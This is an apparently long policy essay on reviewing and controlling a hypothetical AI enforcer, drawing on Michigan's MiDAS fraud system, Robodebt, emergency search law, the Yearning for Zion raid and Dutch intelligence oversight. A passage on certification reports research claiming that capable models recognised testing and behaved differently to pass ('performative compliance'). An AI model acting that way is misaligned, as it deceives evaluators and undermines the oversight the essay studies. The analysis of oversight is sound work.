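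Review needs a trigger, which here was the protest Bauserman filed on time through the agency's website. Someone then has to examine the record. The agency sent the protest to a separate hearing office, which sent it back, and the agency eventually read the information he had submitted. The reviewer also needs a standard. The agency asked whether he had been eligible and whether he had concealed anything, and on 30 September 2015 it decided in his favor on both questions. As a remedy, it declared its earlier findings "null and void" and returned his money. It had seized his tax refund in June, while the protest was still pending.

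A review should also change what happens to other people, but Bauserman's didn't. The agency had already stopped letting its computer decide fraud cases alone the month before. Thousands of people with similar findings against them waited until 2016 or 2017 for the agency to recheck their cases.

A reviewer can ask whether a decision was right, as the agency did for Bauserman, or whether it was reasonable given what the decision-maker knew at the time. Suppose the AI enforcer estimates a 50% chance that people are being held captive in the closed settlement, searches it, and finds that everyone is free to leave. The search was mistaken but reasonable, because the estimate was above the illustrative 20% threshold. A framework could use both standards, compensating the members for any mistaken search but sanctioning the enforcer's operators only for an unreasonable one.

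### Complaints and audits

A complaint started Bauserman's review, but an audit can also start one. McCubbins and Schwartz drew the same distinction in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), a study of how the US Congress oversees government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, and it acts when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms, because a patrol spends much of its time on conduct that nobody objects to. Congress may therefore be overseeing agencies efficiently even when it seems to neglect them.

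Review prompted by complaints works only if somebody complains and Congress responds. Bellodi, in *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy*, studied 13 million public comments on proposed regulations and found that members of Congress respond to such signals selectively. Jongkon Lee warns, in an abstract in ScienceGate's *Congressional oversight*, that complaints can also be biased or false. Routine patrols don't depend on complaints, but somebody has to want to do them. Kamarck writes in *A Congressional Oversight Office* that Congress has largely stopped doing them because of polarization.

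Which trigger would lead to a review of the settlement case depends on the enforcer's mistake. A wrongful raid would bring plenty of complaints, provided that the members could reach the reviewers. If the enforcer wrongly does nothing, the only alarm is the message the woman sent to the enforcer itself. If the enforcer decides that the message is a forgery, nobody else might ever learn that it arrived. A framework could fix this by sending a copy of every such message straight to the reviewers, but no complaint procedure helps a captive who can't send a message.

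An audit could help her if the auditors also examine cases in which the enforcer did nothing. Random selection would be a poor way to find her, because if the auditors look at 50 of 5,000 communities a year, the settlement has a 1% chance of being picked each year. They would do better to start with warning signs they measure themselves. About thirty people used to leave the settlement each year, so about 45 would have been expected to leave in the eighteen months when nobody did. Auditors who began with the largest unexplained gaps of this kind would probably reach the settlement early.

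### Evidence that only a later reviewer sees

A later reviewer knows what the intervention found, doesn't delay it, and can hear the other side. In the settlement, the reviewers would know things a magistrate couldn't know in advance, such as how many adults told investigators in private that they wanted to leave and whether there was any livestock behind the fence. They could also ask whether the investigators had gone into rooms they had no reason to enter.

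Michigan's figures give a rough idea of how much the other side's evidence matters. By May 2017 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency had rechecked 14,454 fraud findings that the computer had started and staff had handled in some way, and had reversed 6,872 of them (47.5%). According to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), 15% of the reversals happened because staff contacted the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5%, the agency already had the information but had received it after making its decision. So more than one reversal in five depended on evidence that the agency didn't have when it accused the person. The Inspector General's audits of the FBI's surveillance applications likewise found errors that the judges had missed.

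### MiDAS and Robodebt

MiDAS went into use in October 2013. The state wanted the software to decide as much of each claim as possible by itself, according to the court opinion in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*. When the software flagged a claim, the agency sent the person a questionnaire. Certain multiple-choice answers, or a failure to reply, led to a finding of fraud. The person then had 30 days to protest before the finding became final. Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), which summarises an earlier ruling in the same lawsuit, adds that most people learned of the finding too late to appeal, though the court was still relying on the claimants' allegations at that stage.

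Many of the errors came from how the agency averaged wages. Employers reported a total for each quarter, and the agency spread it evenly over the 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven would appear to have earned about $460 in each week of the claim. This practice accounted for 72% of the reversals in the May 2017 figures. The US Department of Labor later disallowed it.

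The state first reviewed about 22,000 of the computer's findings and found that 93% were wrong. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that this prompted Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, to call for a review of every case the computer had decided. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency eventually rechecked every unappealed fraud penalty from the period and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

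| How the agency first decided | Cases rechecked | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | about 70% |

A reversed fraud finding doesn't always mean that the person had received the right amount. Most people whose findings the agency reversed had been overpaid but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The agency also reversed wage-averaging cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so some people who had cheated probably benefited. Even so, the state had penalised all of them for fraud, and it couldn't support the charge in about 44,000 cases.

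The investigators' lower reversal rate suggests that involving a person before the penalty helps. It isn't strong evidence, because the cases that went to investigators may have differed from the ones the computer decided alone. 44% is still a very high error rate for a human check.

Only 4,955 cases from the period, about 7% of the total, had gone through an appeal. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites a state audit which found that only 8% of appeals had ended with the fraud finding upheld. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so that figure alone couldn't show that the other findings were bad. But it gave the agency a good reason to check a random sample of them, and a few hundred cases would have been enough.

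The agency took 22 months to stop the automatic decisions and two more years to finish rechecking the old ones. It then began refunding $20.8 million. Bauserman's class action took nearly nine years, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). The court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024), more than ten years after MiDAS went into use.

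Only people who had paid, or lost a tax refund, without a chance to be heard could share in the settlement, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). The 3,206 people who qualified were about 8% of the roughly 40,000 whom the agency says it wrongly accused. Together they had lost $5.16 million, and the lawyers' fees came to about $6.6 million, according to WXYZ's *3,000 Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud*. The limit makes some sense because in many cases the agency had never collected the penalty, but a false accusation of fraud can also harm people who never pay anything.

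The Australian government made a similar mistake with yearly figures in Robodebt, an automated scheme that began in 2016. It averaged the annual income on tax office records over the year and compared the result with what people on benefits had reported each fortnight. Where the two didn't match, it demanded repayment unless the person could show the debt was wrong. In 2019 the government conceded that averaging alone wasn't a lawful basis for a debt, and it later agreed to repay hundreds of thousands of people.

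Both systems counted silence against the accused. An enforcer would have to be careful not to take a settlement's failure to answer its questions as proof of guilt, or a lack of complaints from members as proof that they are content.

### Who pays for a wrong decision

In the United States, an official sued for damages can usually claim qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established. Patti Jo Cahoo and other claimants sued nineteen Michigan agency staff and three contractors. The trial court refused to allow a class action, which left four plaintiffs, and dismissed the claims against all but two of the staff. In 2023 a federal appeals court gave those two immunity.

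The appeals court didn't decide whether the questionnaires and notices were unconstitutional. It found that the two supervisors could not have known from earlier cases that the documents were unconstitutional. None of the four plaintiffs had lost ongoing benefits, and the state had told them how to appeal months or years before it took their money.

Because the court left the constitutional question open, the next official who designs such forms still has no ruling against them. An AI enforcer would do many things that nobody had done before, and this kind of immunity could protect its operators almost every time. However, the same court held in 2019 that cutting off benefits without a hearing would violate clearly established rights even if a computer did it. So new technology doesn't by itself bring immunity, but unusual facts can. One of the two supervisors, Sharon Moffett-Massey, had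 run the agency. The state reassigned her to special projects in January 2017, the Associated Press (2017) reported.

The US Supreme Court has also made it much harder to claim damages directly under the federal Constitution. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) says that *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) all but ended such claims unless Congress has authorized them. In Bauserman's case, however, the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that people can claim damages from the state itself for violations of the state constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. Two of the three dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a claim.

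Michigan's approach would work better for an AI enforcer than lawsuits against individual officials. There may be no single official who made the decision, but the body that runs the enforcer can pay compensation and change the system.

A right to sue can also expire. Karl Williams, who sued with Bauserman, lost his claim because he filed more than six months after the state first took his property. The settlement's members might not find out for years that the enforcer had read their letters, so their time limit should start once they know and can safely complain.

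An earlier approval can also protect an act from challenge. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use evidence from a search under an invalid warrant because the officers had reasonably relied on it. Courts exclude evidence mainly to deter police misconduct, and the Court saw little to deter when an officer does what a judge has allowed. In *Messerschmidt v. Millender* (2012), the Court gave officers immunity from damages over a warrant that critics thought far too broad, partly because a magistrate had approved it. Neither ruling protects an officer who lied to get the warrant or relied on one with an obvious defect, such as the warrant in *Groh v. Ramirez* that didn't list the weapons to be seized.

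The Utah figures make this protection look too generous. A judge who skims an affidavit in three minutes may miss what is wrong with it, and his signature then makes the search harder to challenge. The deterrence argument also fits an AI enforcer badly, because its reviewers would mainly want to find and correct mistakes, whether or not anybody had approved the act. A framework could have reviewers count prior approval in the operators' favour when they consider a sanction, but ignore it when they decide whether the enforcer got the facts wrong.

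### What deterrence means for an AI

Liability deters a person if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, is greater than what he gains by breaking the rule. If skipping a check saves an official the equivalent of $1,000 and the fine is $10,000, the fine deters him only if he thinks the chance of being caught is more than 10%.

Michigan's agency may have had little reason to look for its own errors. Michigan Public reported that the fund receiving the penalties grew from about $3 million to $155 million and helped balance the state budget. Some of that money presumably came from real fraud, but false findings could also bring in revenue, and correcting them cost the state money.

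An AI agent has no salary to lose and can't go to prison, but *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) discusses legal arrangements that would let regulators penalise one directly. A fine could come from a separate pool of assets, such as a computing budget held in escrow, and regulators could revoke the agent's licence to use computing power if it kept attempting unlawful acts. These penalties deter the agent only if the prospect of losing the money or the licence affects its behaviour, in which case it also has a reason to avoid being caught. Otherwise, the fine affects only the people who paid into the pool.

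A finding against an AI enforcer achieves little unless engineers change the system or its operators lose enough that they order the change. The operators could lose money, the contract to run the enforcer, or the power it misused. A fine smaller than the savings from careless work wouldn't be enough.

Correcting a system has an advantage over disciplining people because one change can reach every copy at once. A manager who corrects one caseworker may leave a hundred others with the same bad habit. When Michigan switched off the automatic decisions, it stopped that source of error in every new case.

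An uncorrected error spreads just as widely. Acting alone, the computer made about 34,000 findings that the agency later reversed, roughly 50 a day. Bauserman's protest took 301 days from accusation to reversal. At 50 a day, a fault would produce about 15,000 more wrong findings while the first person to protest waited that long for an answer.

Reviewers of an AI enforcer should therefore check whether an error in one case has affected others. Suppose they find that nobody was captive in the settlement, and that the enforcer had counted too few departures because trees hid part of the road from the satellite. The same fault could affect every community in a forest. The reviewers should look for other decisions that relied on such counts, and suspend new searches based on them until engineers have fixed the problem. The engineers would also have to test the corrected system on old cases, since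 a change that prevents false alarms in forests might make the enforcer miss real captives elsewhere.

### Adding checks before deployment

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when the person they work for would benefit. They think a combination of liability and checks before deployment is likely to work best. As Hernandez Delgado summarises their argument, existing forms of liability such as civil penalties could apply to AI, but would often be inadequate when the stakes are high, because violations may be hard to detect, immunities limit what victims can recover, and companies can arrange to have little money to pay. In high-risk fields, especially government, O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore allow an AI system only after somebody had certified that it follows the law well enough. Less risky uses might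 need only published evaluations or documented controls.

Michigan's experience supports O'Keefe and colleagues. If the agency had tested MiDAS on a few hundred old claims for which it had weekly wage records, it would very probably have found the averaging error before accusing anyone. The claimants also ran into the immunity problem. But O'Keefe and colleagues' further suggestion, that the law should treat some administrative acts induced by AI as void, would help only with reversible interventions, such as a fine on the settlement's elders.

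Hernandez Delgado doubts that certification is reliable. She cites experiments in which capable models recognised that they were being tested and changed their behaviour to pass. A system might therefore appear to follow the law during testing and break it later, which she calls "performative compliance". She wants monitoring after deployment, with the power to restrict what the system can do. That leaves later reviewers with a lot to do, and they may be slow to discover what an AI agent has done.

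Judges are unlikely to be able to check such a system themselves. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that when an agency uses AI to make decisions, courts review its audit records. He calls this "deference to audit". The agency would keep a dossier on each system, covering its purpose, data, test results, monitoring plan, changes and responsible officials. If independent auditors confirmed that the agency met set standards, courts would presume that the technical part of its decisions was reasonable. Otherwise, courts would be more sceptical.

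Caputo considers asking agencies to explain each AI-assisted decision instead, but worries that they would invent explanations afterwards that had little to do with how the system reached its answer. He also prefers monitoring to waiting for lawsuits, since a lawsuit usually means somebody has already been harmed. The courts would make sure that the monitoring, or patrols in McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, takes place.

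A dossier on MiDAS would have had to include its error rate, which might well have stopped the agency from using it. But deference to an audit has a weakness similar to that of *Leon*, because an earlier check makes a later decision harder to challenge. Caputo would let challengers win by showing a specific flaw that the audit had missed, and they could use the dossier to look for one. A company with its own experts could find such a flaw more easily than someone like Teddy Broe, another of the Michigan plaintiffs, who owed more than $8,000 and said the agency's notices had never reached him.

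Good overall results also can't show that the enforcer judged a particular case correctly. If it judges captivity correctly 95% of the time, the settlement may still be among the other 5%, and its members would need a reviewer to examine the evidence about them.

Courts would also have to decide what to do with thousands of decisions made by a faulty system. Caputo notes that cancelling all of them could harm people the fault didn't affect and overwhelm the agency. He thinks it may often be better to leave the decisions in force while the agency corrects them, unless the system has systematically denied benefits to people entitled to them.

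In Michigan, cancelling all 40,195 of the computer's own findings would have cleared about 34,000 people's cases without making them wait for the agency to recheck each one, but it would also have cancelled about 6,000 findings that the agency later confirmed. A framework could set a maximum error rate in advance. If a random sample of one type of the enforcer's decisions exceeded that rate, the reviewers would cancel every decision of that type and make the enforcer justify any it wanted to restore.

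## Acting first and seeking approval within hours or days

Under an emergency exception, an enforcer acts first but must then apply to an independent body for approval within a fixed time, whether or not anybody complains. If the body refuses, the intervention ends. Michigan's unemployment agency also acted first, but it reviewed its accusation against Grant Bauserman only because he protested. A framework might include an emergency exception, alongside prior authorization and later review, for cases in which even a quick ruling would come too late. For example, the elders might be about to drive the woman who sent the message out of the settlement when a warrant couldn't be issued until the next morning.

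Existing emergency powers vary a good deal in how soon officials must seek approval, and one has no deadline at all.

| Power | When officials must seek approval | If they don't get it |
|---|---|---|
| US police enter a home to save a life | Never | A court may exclude the evidence if there is a prosecution |
| US government starts secret surveillance | Within 7 days | The surveillance stops, and the government loses most uses of what it learned |
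| EU police start live facial recognition | Within 24 hours | The use stops and the police delete the data |
| Texas officials take a child from home | At a first hearing by the next working day and a full hearing within 14 days | The child goes home |

### Entering a home to save a life

American police can enter a home without a warrant when they have an "objectively reasonable basis for believing" that someone inside is seriously injured or about to be. The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006). Officers answering a noise complaint had looked through a kitchen window and seen a teenager punch an adult, who spat blood into the sink. They went in through a screen door and stopped the fight.

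The U.S. Supreme Court's *Case v. Montana* (2026) involved harder facts. William Case told his ex-girlfriend on the phone that he was going to kill himself. She heard a click, then a pop, then nothing, and called the police. The officers knocked and shouted, and through the windows they saw an empty holster and what looked like a suicide note. About 40 minutes after arriving, they went in with long guns and a ballistic shield. Case threw open a closet curtain while holding something that looked like a gun, and an officer shot him in the abdomen. He recovered, and a jury convicted him of assaulting a police officer.

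The justices unanimously held that the entry was lawful. Case argued that police should need probable cause, but Justice Elena Kagan wrote that judges had developed that standard for criminal investigations and that it would suit rescues poorly. The Court also rejected Montana's weaker test, which required only specific facts that made an officer suspect someone was in trouble. Once inside, officers may search only as far as they reasonably need to deal with the emergency and keep themselves safe.

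Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but warned that police can create the danger they came to prevent. Case had threatened to shoot any officers who came, and once before he had seemed to be trying to get the police to kill him. She cited a report that found 178 cases in two years in which officers shot and killed the people they had come to help. If an enforcer sent a squad to the settlement's gate at night, it could start a fight that nobody inside had planned. The enforcer's request for approval should cover the risks of both going in and waiting.

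No rule required the officers to ask a judge to approve the entry afterwards. Courts examined it only because Montana prosecuted Case and he tried to exclude the evidence. If the officers had found him asleep, they would probably never have had to justify the entry to anyone independent. They spent 40 minutes outside before going in, which was long enough for an on-call reviewer to hear the facts by telephone.

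The Court keeps the exception narrow by requiring a danger of serious injury. In *Caniglia v. Strom* (2021), police had taken two handguns from a man's home after he agreed to go to a hospital for psychiatric tests. Lower courts accepted that the officers were looking after the community, but the Supreme Court refused to recognise such an open-ended power. The woman's message wouldn't justify entering the settlement without a warrant, because it mentions missing identity papers but no injury. If she wrote that the guards were beating her, investigators could go in to find her, but they couldn't copy the elders' files while they were there.

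Justice Neil Gorsuch traced the exception to a much older rule that lets any private person enter another's property if doing so reasonably appears necessary to prevent serious harm. A framework with that rule would let neighbours rescue a captive too, which Kukathas's Federation of Liberty makes very difficult. The rule would also give neighbours with a grudge a reason to claim they had seen an emergency.

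### Seven days or 24 hours

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court normally gets a proposed application at least a week before the government wants a ruling. In an emergency, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the Attorney General authorize a wiretap immediately if there is no time to get a court order and the facts would justify one. The Attorney General must tell one of the court's judges at the time, and the government must apply to the court within seven days. If no judge has approved the wiretap by then, it must stop. If the court refuses, prosecutors can't use anything from the wiretap as evidence, and officials can't use information about Americans for other purposes unless the person consents or the information points to a threat of death or serious injury.

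The European Union's AI Act sets a shorter deadline for live facial recognition. Article 5 bans the police from using it in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnap victim, preventing an imminent threat to life or locating a suspect in a serious crime. Each use needs prior approval from a judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In an urgent case, the police may start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results, according to the text published by Prighter, a compliance company.

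The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July but left the urgent procedure in place. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendment, reports that it rolled back nothing already in force. The amendment added two prohibitions to Article 5, neither about facial recognition. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), by the law firm Abreu Advogados, gives 2 December 2026 as the date they start to apply.

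Under *Recital 35*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the police can claim urgency only when it is "effectively and objectively impossible" to get approval before starting. They must also keep the use to a minimum and explain why they couldn't ask earlier.

But the 24-hour deadline applies only to the request, and Article 5 sets no deadline for the decision. If an authority took a week to decide, the cameras could keep running unless national law prevented it. The American surveillance law gives the government longer to apply but ends the wiretap automatically if no judge has approved it. A framework could combine the short deadline with the automatic stop, so that a delayed review would end an intervention instead of prolonging it. That framework would need a reviewer on duty at all hours, because an unanswered request could also end a justified rescue.

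The EU rule is also limited to systems that identify people remotely, in real time, in a publicly accessible space and for law enforcement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The ban does not cover police who run the same comparison later on recorded footage, as Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains.

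### Keeping the exception rare

While the EU was negotiating the Act, the European office of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned that police facial recognition would become "the rule and not the exception" unless legislators pushed back, according to Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe*. Any emergency power carries this risk, because it lets the enforcer act without first waiting for approval and possibly being refused.

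A short deadline for seeking approval limits the harm from unfounded emergencies, but only if reviewers reject the unfounded requests. Suppose an enforcer starts monitoring 10 communities a year over unfounded emergencies, and reviewers stop each case as soon as they get the request. A seven-day deadline then allows up to 70 days of wrongful monitoring in total, and a 24-hour deadline allows up to 10.

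The enforcer has less reason to gamble on later approval if it loses everything it gained when approval is refused. However, investigators who have read a letter can't forget it, and they may later claim to have learned the same fact in another way, so a team that hasn't seen the deleted material should handle any new application. If the enforcer frees a captive without having had good grounds to enter, nobody should send her back. The penalty would have to fall on the operators instead, perhaps by suspending their emergency power.

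Published counts could show whether use of the exception is growing, but the existing ones do this poorly. The American courts' yearly figures sort surveillance applications by outcome, so a wiretap already running for six days is counted the same way as one a judge approved in advance. The AI Act requires national authorities to report the number and outcome of decisions by judges and other reviewers on requests, but not how many requests were urgent. Police don't apply to anyone for home entries like the one in Montana, so there are no applications to count.

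A framework should require publishing the share of interventions that began as emergencies and the share of those that reviewers refused. If half of all interventions begin as emergencies, prior authorization is no longer the normal procedure, even if reviewers approve every one.

### The raid on the Yearning for Zion ranch

In 2008 Texas officials used both a warrant and an emergency power on a community much like the settlement. The Yearning for Zion ranch, near the town of Eldorado, was home to members of the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, some of whom practised polygamy. The ranch had a fence, a locked gate and a manned guard house. The Court of Civil Appeals of Texas describes the searches in detail in *Michael Emack v. State* (2011).

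On 29 and 30 March, a crisis hotline received six calls from somebody who said she was 16, pregnant and the mother of a baby. She said she lived at the ranch as the fourth wife of a man who abused her physically and sexually, and that she was afraid to escape because of the guard house. The hotline workers believed her. A Texas Ranger took sworn statements from them and learned that a man with the supposed husband's name was on probation in Arizona for conspiring to commit a sexual offence against a minor.

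At 5:50 p.m. on 3 April, a judge signed a warrant to arrest the man and to search for records of the girl's identity, pregnancies and marriage. A few minutes later the judge ordered that child protection workers be allowed to see the girl and her baby.

There was no such girl. The caller was a woman in Colorado, and the hoax came to light only on 13 April.

The judge had sworn and specific evidence, as a warrant requires. But the Ranger had confirmed only that the man existed, which was no evidence about the caller. Before the search began, someone claiming to be the man phoned the sheriff. The sheriff gave him thirty minutes to contact the police wherever he was, and never heard that he had. The man was living in Arizona, on probation, so a call to the authorities there might have cast doubt on the story before anyone reached the gate.

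Officials entered the ranch that evening. Although the judge's order covered one girl and her baby, caseworkers immediately began interviewing every girl aged 7 to 17. Several said they were married to adult men at the ranch and had children with them. The police didn't find the caller or the man, but they saw beds in the temple and records of marriages. On 6 April the Ranger used these discoveries, the interviews and a tip from a former church member to get a second warrant to search for evidence of other underage marriages and births. He didn't mention in his sworn statement that the police hadn't found the caller.

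Meanwhile, the state's child protection department had begun to remove every child at the ranch. It took 468 without a court order, according to the Texas Supreme Court's *In re Texas Department of Family and Protective Services* (2008), though CBS News later gave the number as 439. Ages were in dispute, so some of those taken may have been adults.

Texas law allowed officials to take a child without an order only if there was no time to get one. The judge signed papers on the evening of 3 April and again on the night of 6 April, so the department could probably have asked for an order about the children in between. The appeal courts didn't rule on that point.

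The department also knew very little about the ranch. Its spokesman had told the Ranger that about 100 people lived there, then said about 250 once the raid had begun. The department then removed more than 400 children.

### What the reviews caught and missed

The law gave the department 14 days to justify the removals at a full hearing, which took place on time, on 17 and 18 April. Scores of lawyers attended, and people who didn't fit in the courtroom sat in the city auditorium. An investigator's affidavit, which the Los Angeles Times reported in *Teen moms reported at sect’s ranch*, described a "widespread pattern and practice" of "spiritual marriages" between young girls and older men. The judge left all the children in state custody.

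The quick review met its deadline but still failed. The law required the judge to decide whether each child was in danger, and even two ten-hour days in court would have left about two and a half minutes per child. The department avoided this problem by arguing that the whole ranch was one household with one belief system, and that no child there was safe.

Thirty-eight mothers appealed, and on 22 May the Texas Court of Appeals ruled in *In re Sara Steed* (2008) that the department hadn't proved its case. The department had identified twenty women and girls who had become pregnant between the ages of 13 and 17, but fifteen of them were now adults, and none of the other five was a child of the appealing mothers. The department had no evidence that any boy, or any girl who hadn't reached puberty, had suffered abuse or was about to. The court accepted that a child raised in that environment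 might face danger someday, but found that this didn't make the danger urgent. The department also hadn't tried to find out whether a milder measure would work.

A week later the Texas Supreme Court agreed that the removals were "not warranted". It pointed out that the judge could have ordered suspected abusers to leave the children's homes, or barred parents from taking children out of the area. Three justices dissented in part, agreeing about the boys and younger girls but saying they would have let the department keep the girls who had reached puberty.

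Those justices had a good point. In December 2008 the department reported that, of the 43 girls aged 12 to 17 it had removed, 12 had married between the ages of 12 and 15, according to Deseret News' *FLDS report says 12 girls married underage* (2008). The department was reviewing its own raid and had an interest in showing that it had been necessary. But the criminal cases also showed serious abuse. Texas prosecuted Michael Emack and nine other residents, and Emack received seven years in prison after pleading no contest to sexually assaulting a child. In 2011 a jury convicted the church's leader, Warren Jeffs, of sexually assaulting girls of 12 and 14.

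The appeal courts had told the judge she could still make other orders to protect the children when she sent them home. But the state closed nearly all the child protection cases within months despite evidence of abuse, according to the Texas Observer's *No Refuge*. The courts had corrected the wrongful removal of hundreds of children, and some girls may have lost help they needed as a result.

Emack and his co-defendants tried to exclude the evidence from the ranch. The appeal court didn't decide whether the first warrant was valid, because it found that the girls' interviews and the former member's tip were enough to justify the second. It also didn't decide whether the caseworkers had been entitled to question every girl, because it held that Emack couldn't object to interviews that hadn't invaded his own privacy. He also complained that the second warrant application didn't mention that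 the caller hadn't been found, but the trial judge had found that the Ranger didn't leave this out deliberately or recklessly.

The children could have objected to the interviews on their own behalf, but they had little reason to in a prosecution for crimes against them. The court therefore did not review the interviews, the most doubtful step of the search, in the case that relied on them most.

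Because the first call was false, a strict version of the EU's deletion rule would have forced Texas to destroy everything it learned, including the evidence against men who had abused children. The Ranger hadn't invented the call, and he had asked a judge before searching. It makes more sense to destroy evidence when the enforcer exaggerated the emergency or ignored the limits of its authority than when an outsider deceived it. An enforcer might then become careless about hoaxes that suit it, so reviewers should record how often its emergencies begin with a false report and how hard it tried to check those reports.

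Some of the harm was permanent, because the courts could return the children but could not undo the weeks infants had spent away from their mothers. The state kept the children for more than six weeks after the hoax came to light. The state's *Eldorado Budgetary Impact* (2008) puts spending by the department alone at over $4.3 million by mid-May, and the Texas Observer puts the final cost of the investigation at $12 million. Delay had also done permanent harm, because most of the twenty who had become pregnant as minors were adults before anyone intervened.

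In Texas, a call about one girl led to interviews with all the girls, and what some of them said led to the removal of every child. If the AI enforcer enters the settlement to save the woman who wrote the message and can't find her, it should have to stop, tell the reviewers she wasn't there, and apply again. In the meantime, it could ask to stay with any member who has reported abuse. To take anyone else away, it should need evidence about that person, and its authority should expire separately for each one.

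## Countries with separate prior and later reviewers

The Texas judge who approved the search of the ranch also held the hearing that left the children in state custody, so she was judging an operation she had helped to start. The Netherlands avoids this by using two bodies. One rules on the intelligence services' requests before they act, and the other examines operations while they run and afterwards. Britain keeps both jobs in one office but gives them to different people.

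### Two Dutch bodies with different access

The Netherlands has two intelligence services, the AIVD, which deals with threats to national security in general, and the MIVD, its military counterpart. Each needs its minister's permission to tap a phone or hack a computer. Since May 2018, the Toetsingscommissie Inzet Bevoegdheden (TIB) has also had to approve that permission. The committee consists of two people with long experience in the judiciary and one technical expert.

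The TIB asks whether the measure is necessary, whether its purpose justifies the intrusion, whether a less intrusive measure would work, whether the service has aimed it as narrowly as possible, and whether the request meets the law's formal requirements. If the TIB finds the permission unlawful, the service may not go ahead. Permission usually lasts three months, after which a service that wants to continue must report what it has found and apply again.

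The second body, the CTIVD, checks whether the services obey the law when they use their powers. CTIVD's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) describes much wider access than the TIB has. The CTIVD's investigators can look directly into the services' systems, and staff must answer their questions, under oath if necessary. The TIB explained in its report for 2021 that it depends mainly on the information in the request. It can't search the services' systems, and secrecy keeps it from consulting public sources. It can only question the services themselves.

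So the body that decides in advance sees mostly the applicant's account, and the body that can open the files usually does so later. The 2017 law also has no provision for the two to share findings. A 2024 law added one, but only for the operations it covers.

### What the TIB refuses

The TIB ruled on 2,159 requests in its first eleven months. It found 4.5% of the AIVD's requests and 5.8% of the MIVD's unlawful, according to Security Management's *AIVD en MIVD meerdere keren teruggefloten* (2019). The TIB (2025) published joint figures for 2022 to 2024, and its next report added the 2025 figures.

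| Year | Requests | Found unlawful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,902 | 67 | 2.3% |
| 2023 | 3,383 | 148 | 4.4% |
| 2024 | 4,445 | 159 | 3.6% |
| 2025 | 4,615 | 206 | 4.5% |

In more than half of the 2025 refusals, the TIB thought the purpose didn't justify the intrusion. The next most common reason was poor targeting, followed by lack of necessity. The services often wanted to use their powers against people they didn't suspect of anything, in order to learn about somebody they did suspect. The TIB sometimes allows this, but much less often than the services would like.

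The services later changed about 70% of the refused requests, for example by using a power in fewer cases, and the TIB then approved them. The other 60 requests were 1.3% of the total. About once a week, then, a service wanted to do something the TIB considered unlawful even after corrections.

The TIB attributed part of the latest rise in its refusal rate to avoidable refusals, where the request left out information or a required consideration. By its count, these made up more than a quarter of its refusals of AIVD requests in 2025 and about 15% of its refusals of MIVD requests. It partly blamed the AIVD's decision to do less legal checking of its own, so the rate rose partly because the AIVD had become careless. The TIB noted that its 2021 refusal rate would have been higher if ministers had not withdrawn some requests after it asked about them.

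Comparing these rates with those of the US surveillance court wouldn't show which reviewers are stricter. The American figures include orders that the judges modified, whereas the Dutch ones count only lawful and unlawful permissions. The applicants, the legal tests and the types of surveillance also differ.

One set of refusals shows more clearly what prior review can do. In June 2021 both services asked to intercept internet traffic in bulk from a cable. They wanted six to eight times as much as in an earlier request, with fewer safeguards. The TIB expected them to store a significant amount of Dutch citizens' traffic and pass some of it to a foreign partner without examining it first. It refused because the services did not say concretely what they would gain. It refused again in November, when they tried to justify tapping one cable route with results from another.

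In 2022 the TIB approved a narrower plan. The services would keep only traffic that matched identifiers of known targets or leads that might point to targets. The leads would still match many other people's traffic, but the design had changed before the services collected the data.

The TIB has since used renewals to assess whether the interception is worthwhile. In its 2025 report, it said the services had expanded their cable work but the amount of useful information still seemed small compared with the volume of data. Renewals therefore give a prior reviewer some of the advantages of a later one. If a framework let its enforcer monitor the settlement for three months at a time, the reviewers could compare the enforcer's predictions with its findings before allowing another three months.

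### Errors that each body finds

The TIB relies on what the services put in their requests, and it has missed serious omissions as a result. In 2021 the services told it that, since May 2018, they had hacked into computers in several operations using unknown vulnerabilities, software flaws that the public and the manufacturer don't know about. They hadn't mentioned this in their requests.

In one case the service had written that it couldn't yet say how it would break in, although it already knew. It then used the flaw without encryption, which could have let another country copy the method. The TIB said it would have refused that request if it had known. An internal investigation by the services uncovered the omissions. The TIB's own questions exposed three other requests in 2021 that contained incorrect information the AIVD claimed to have established by its own research. The TIB refused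 all three but found no sign that the AIVD had misled it on purpose.

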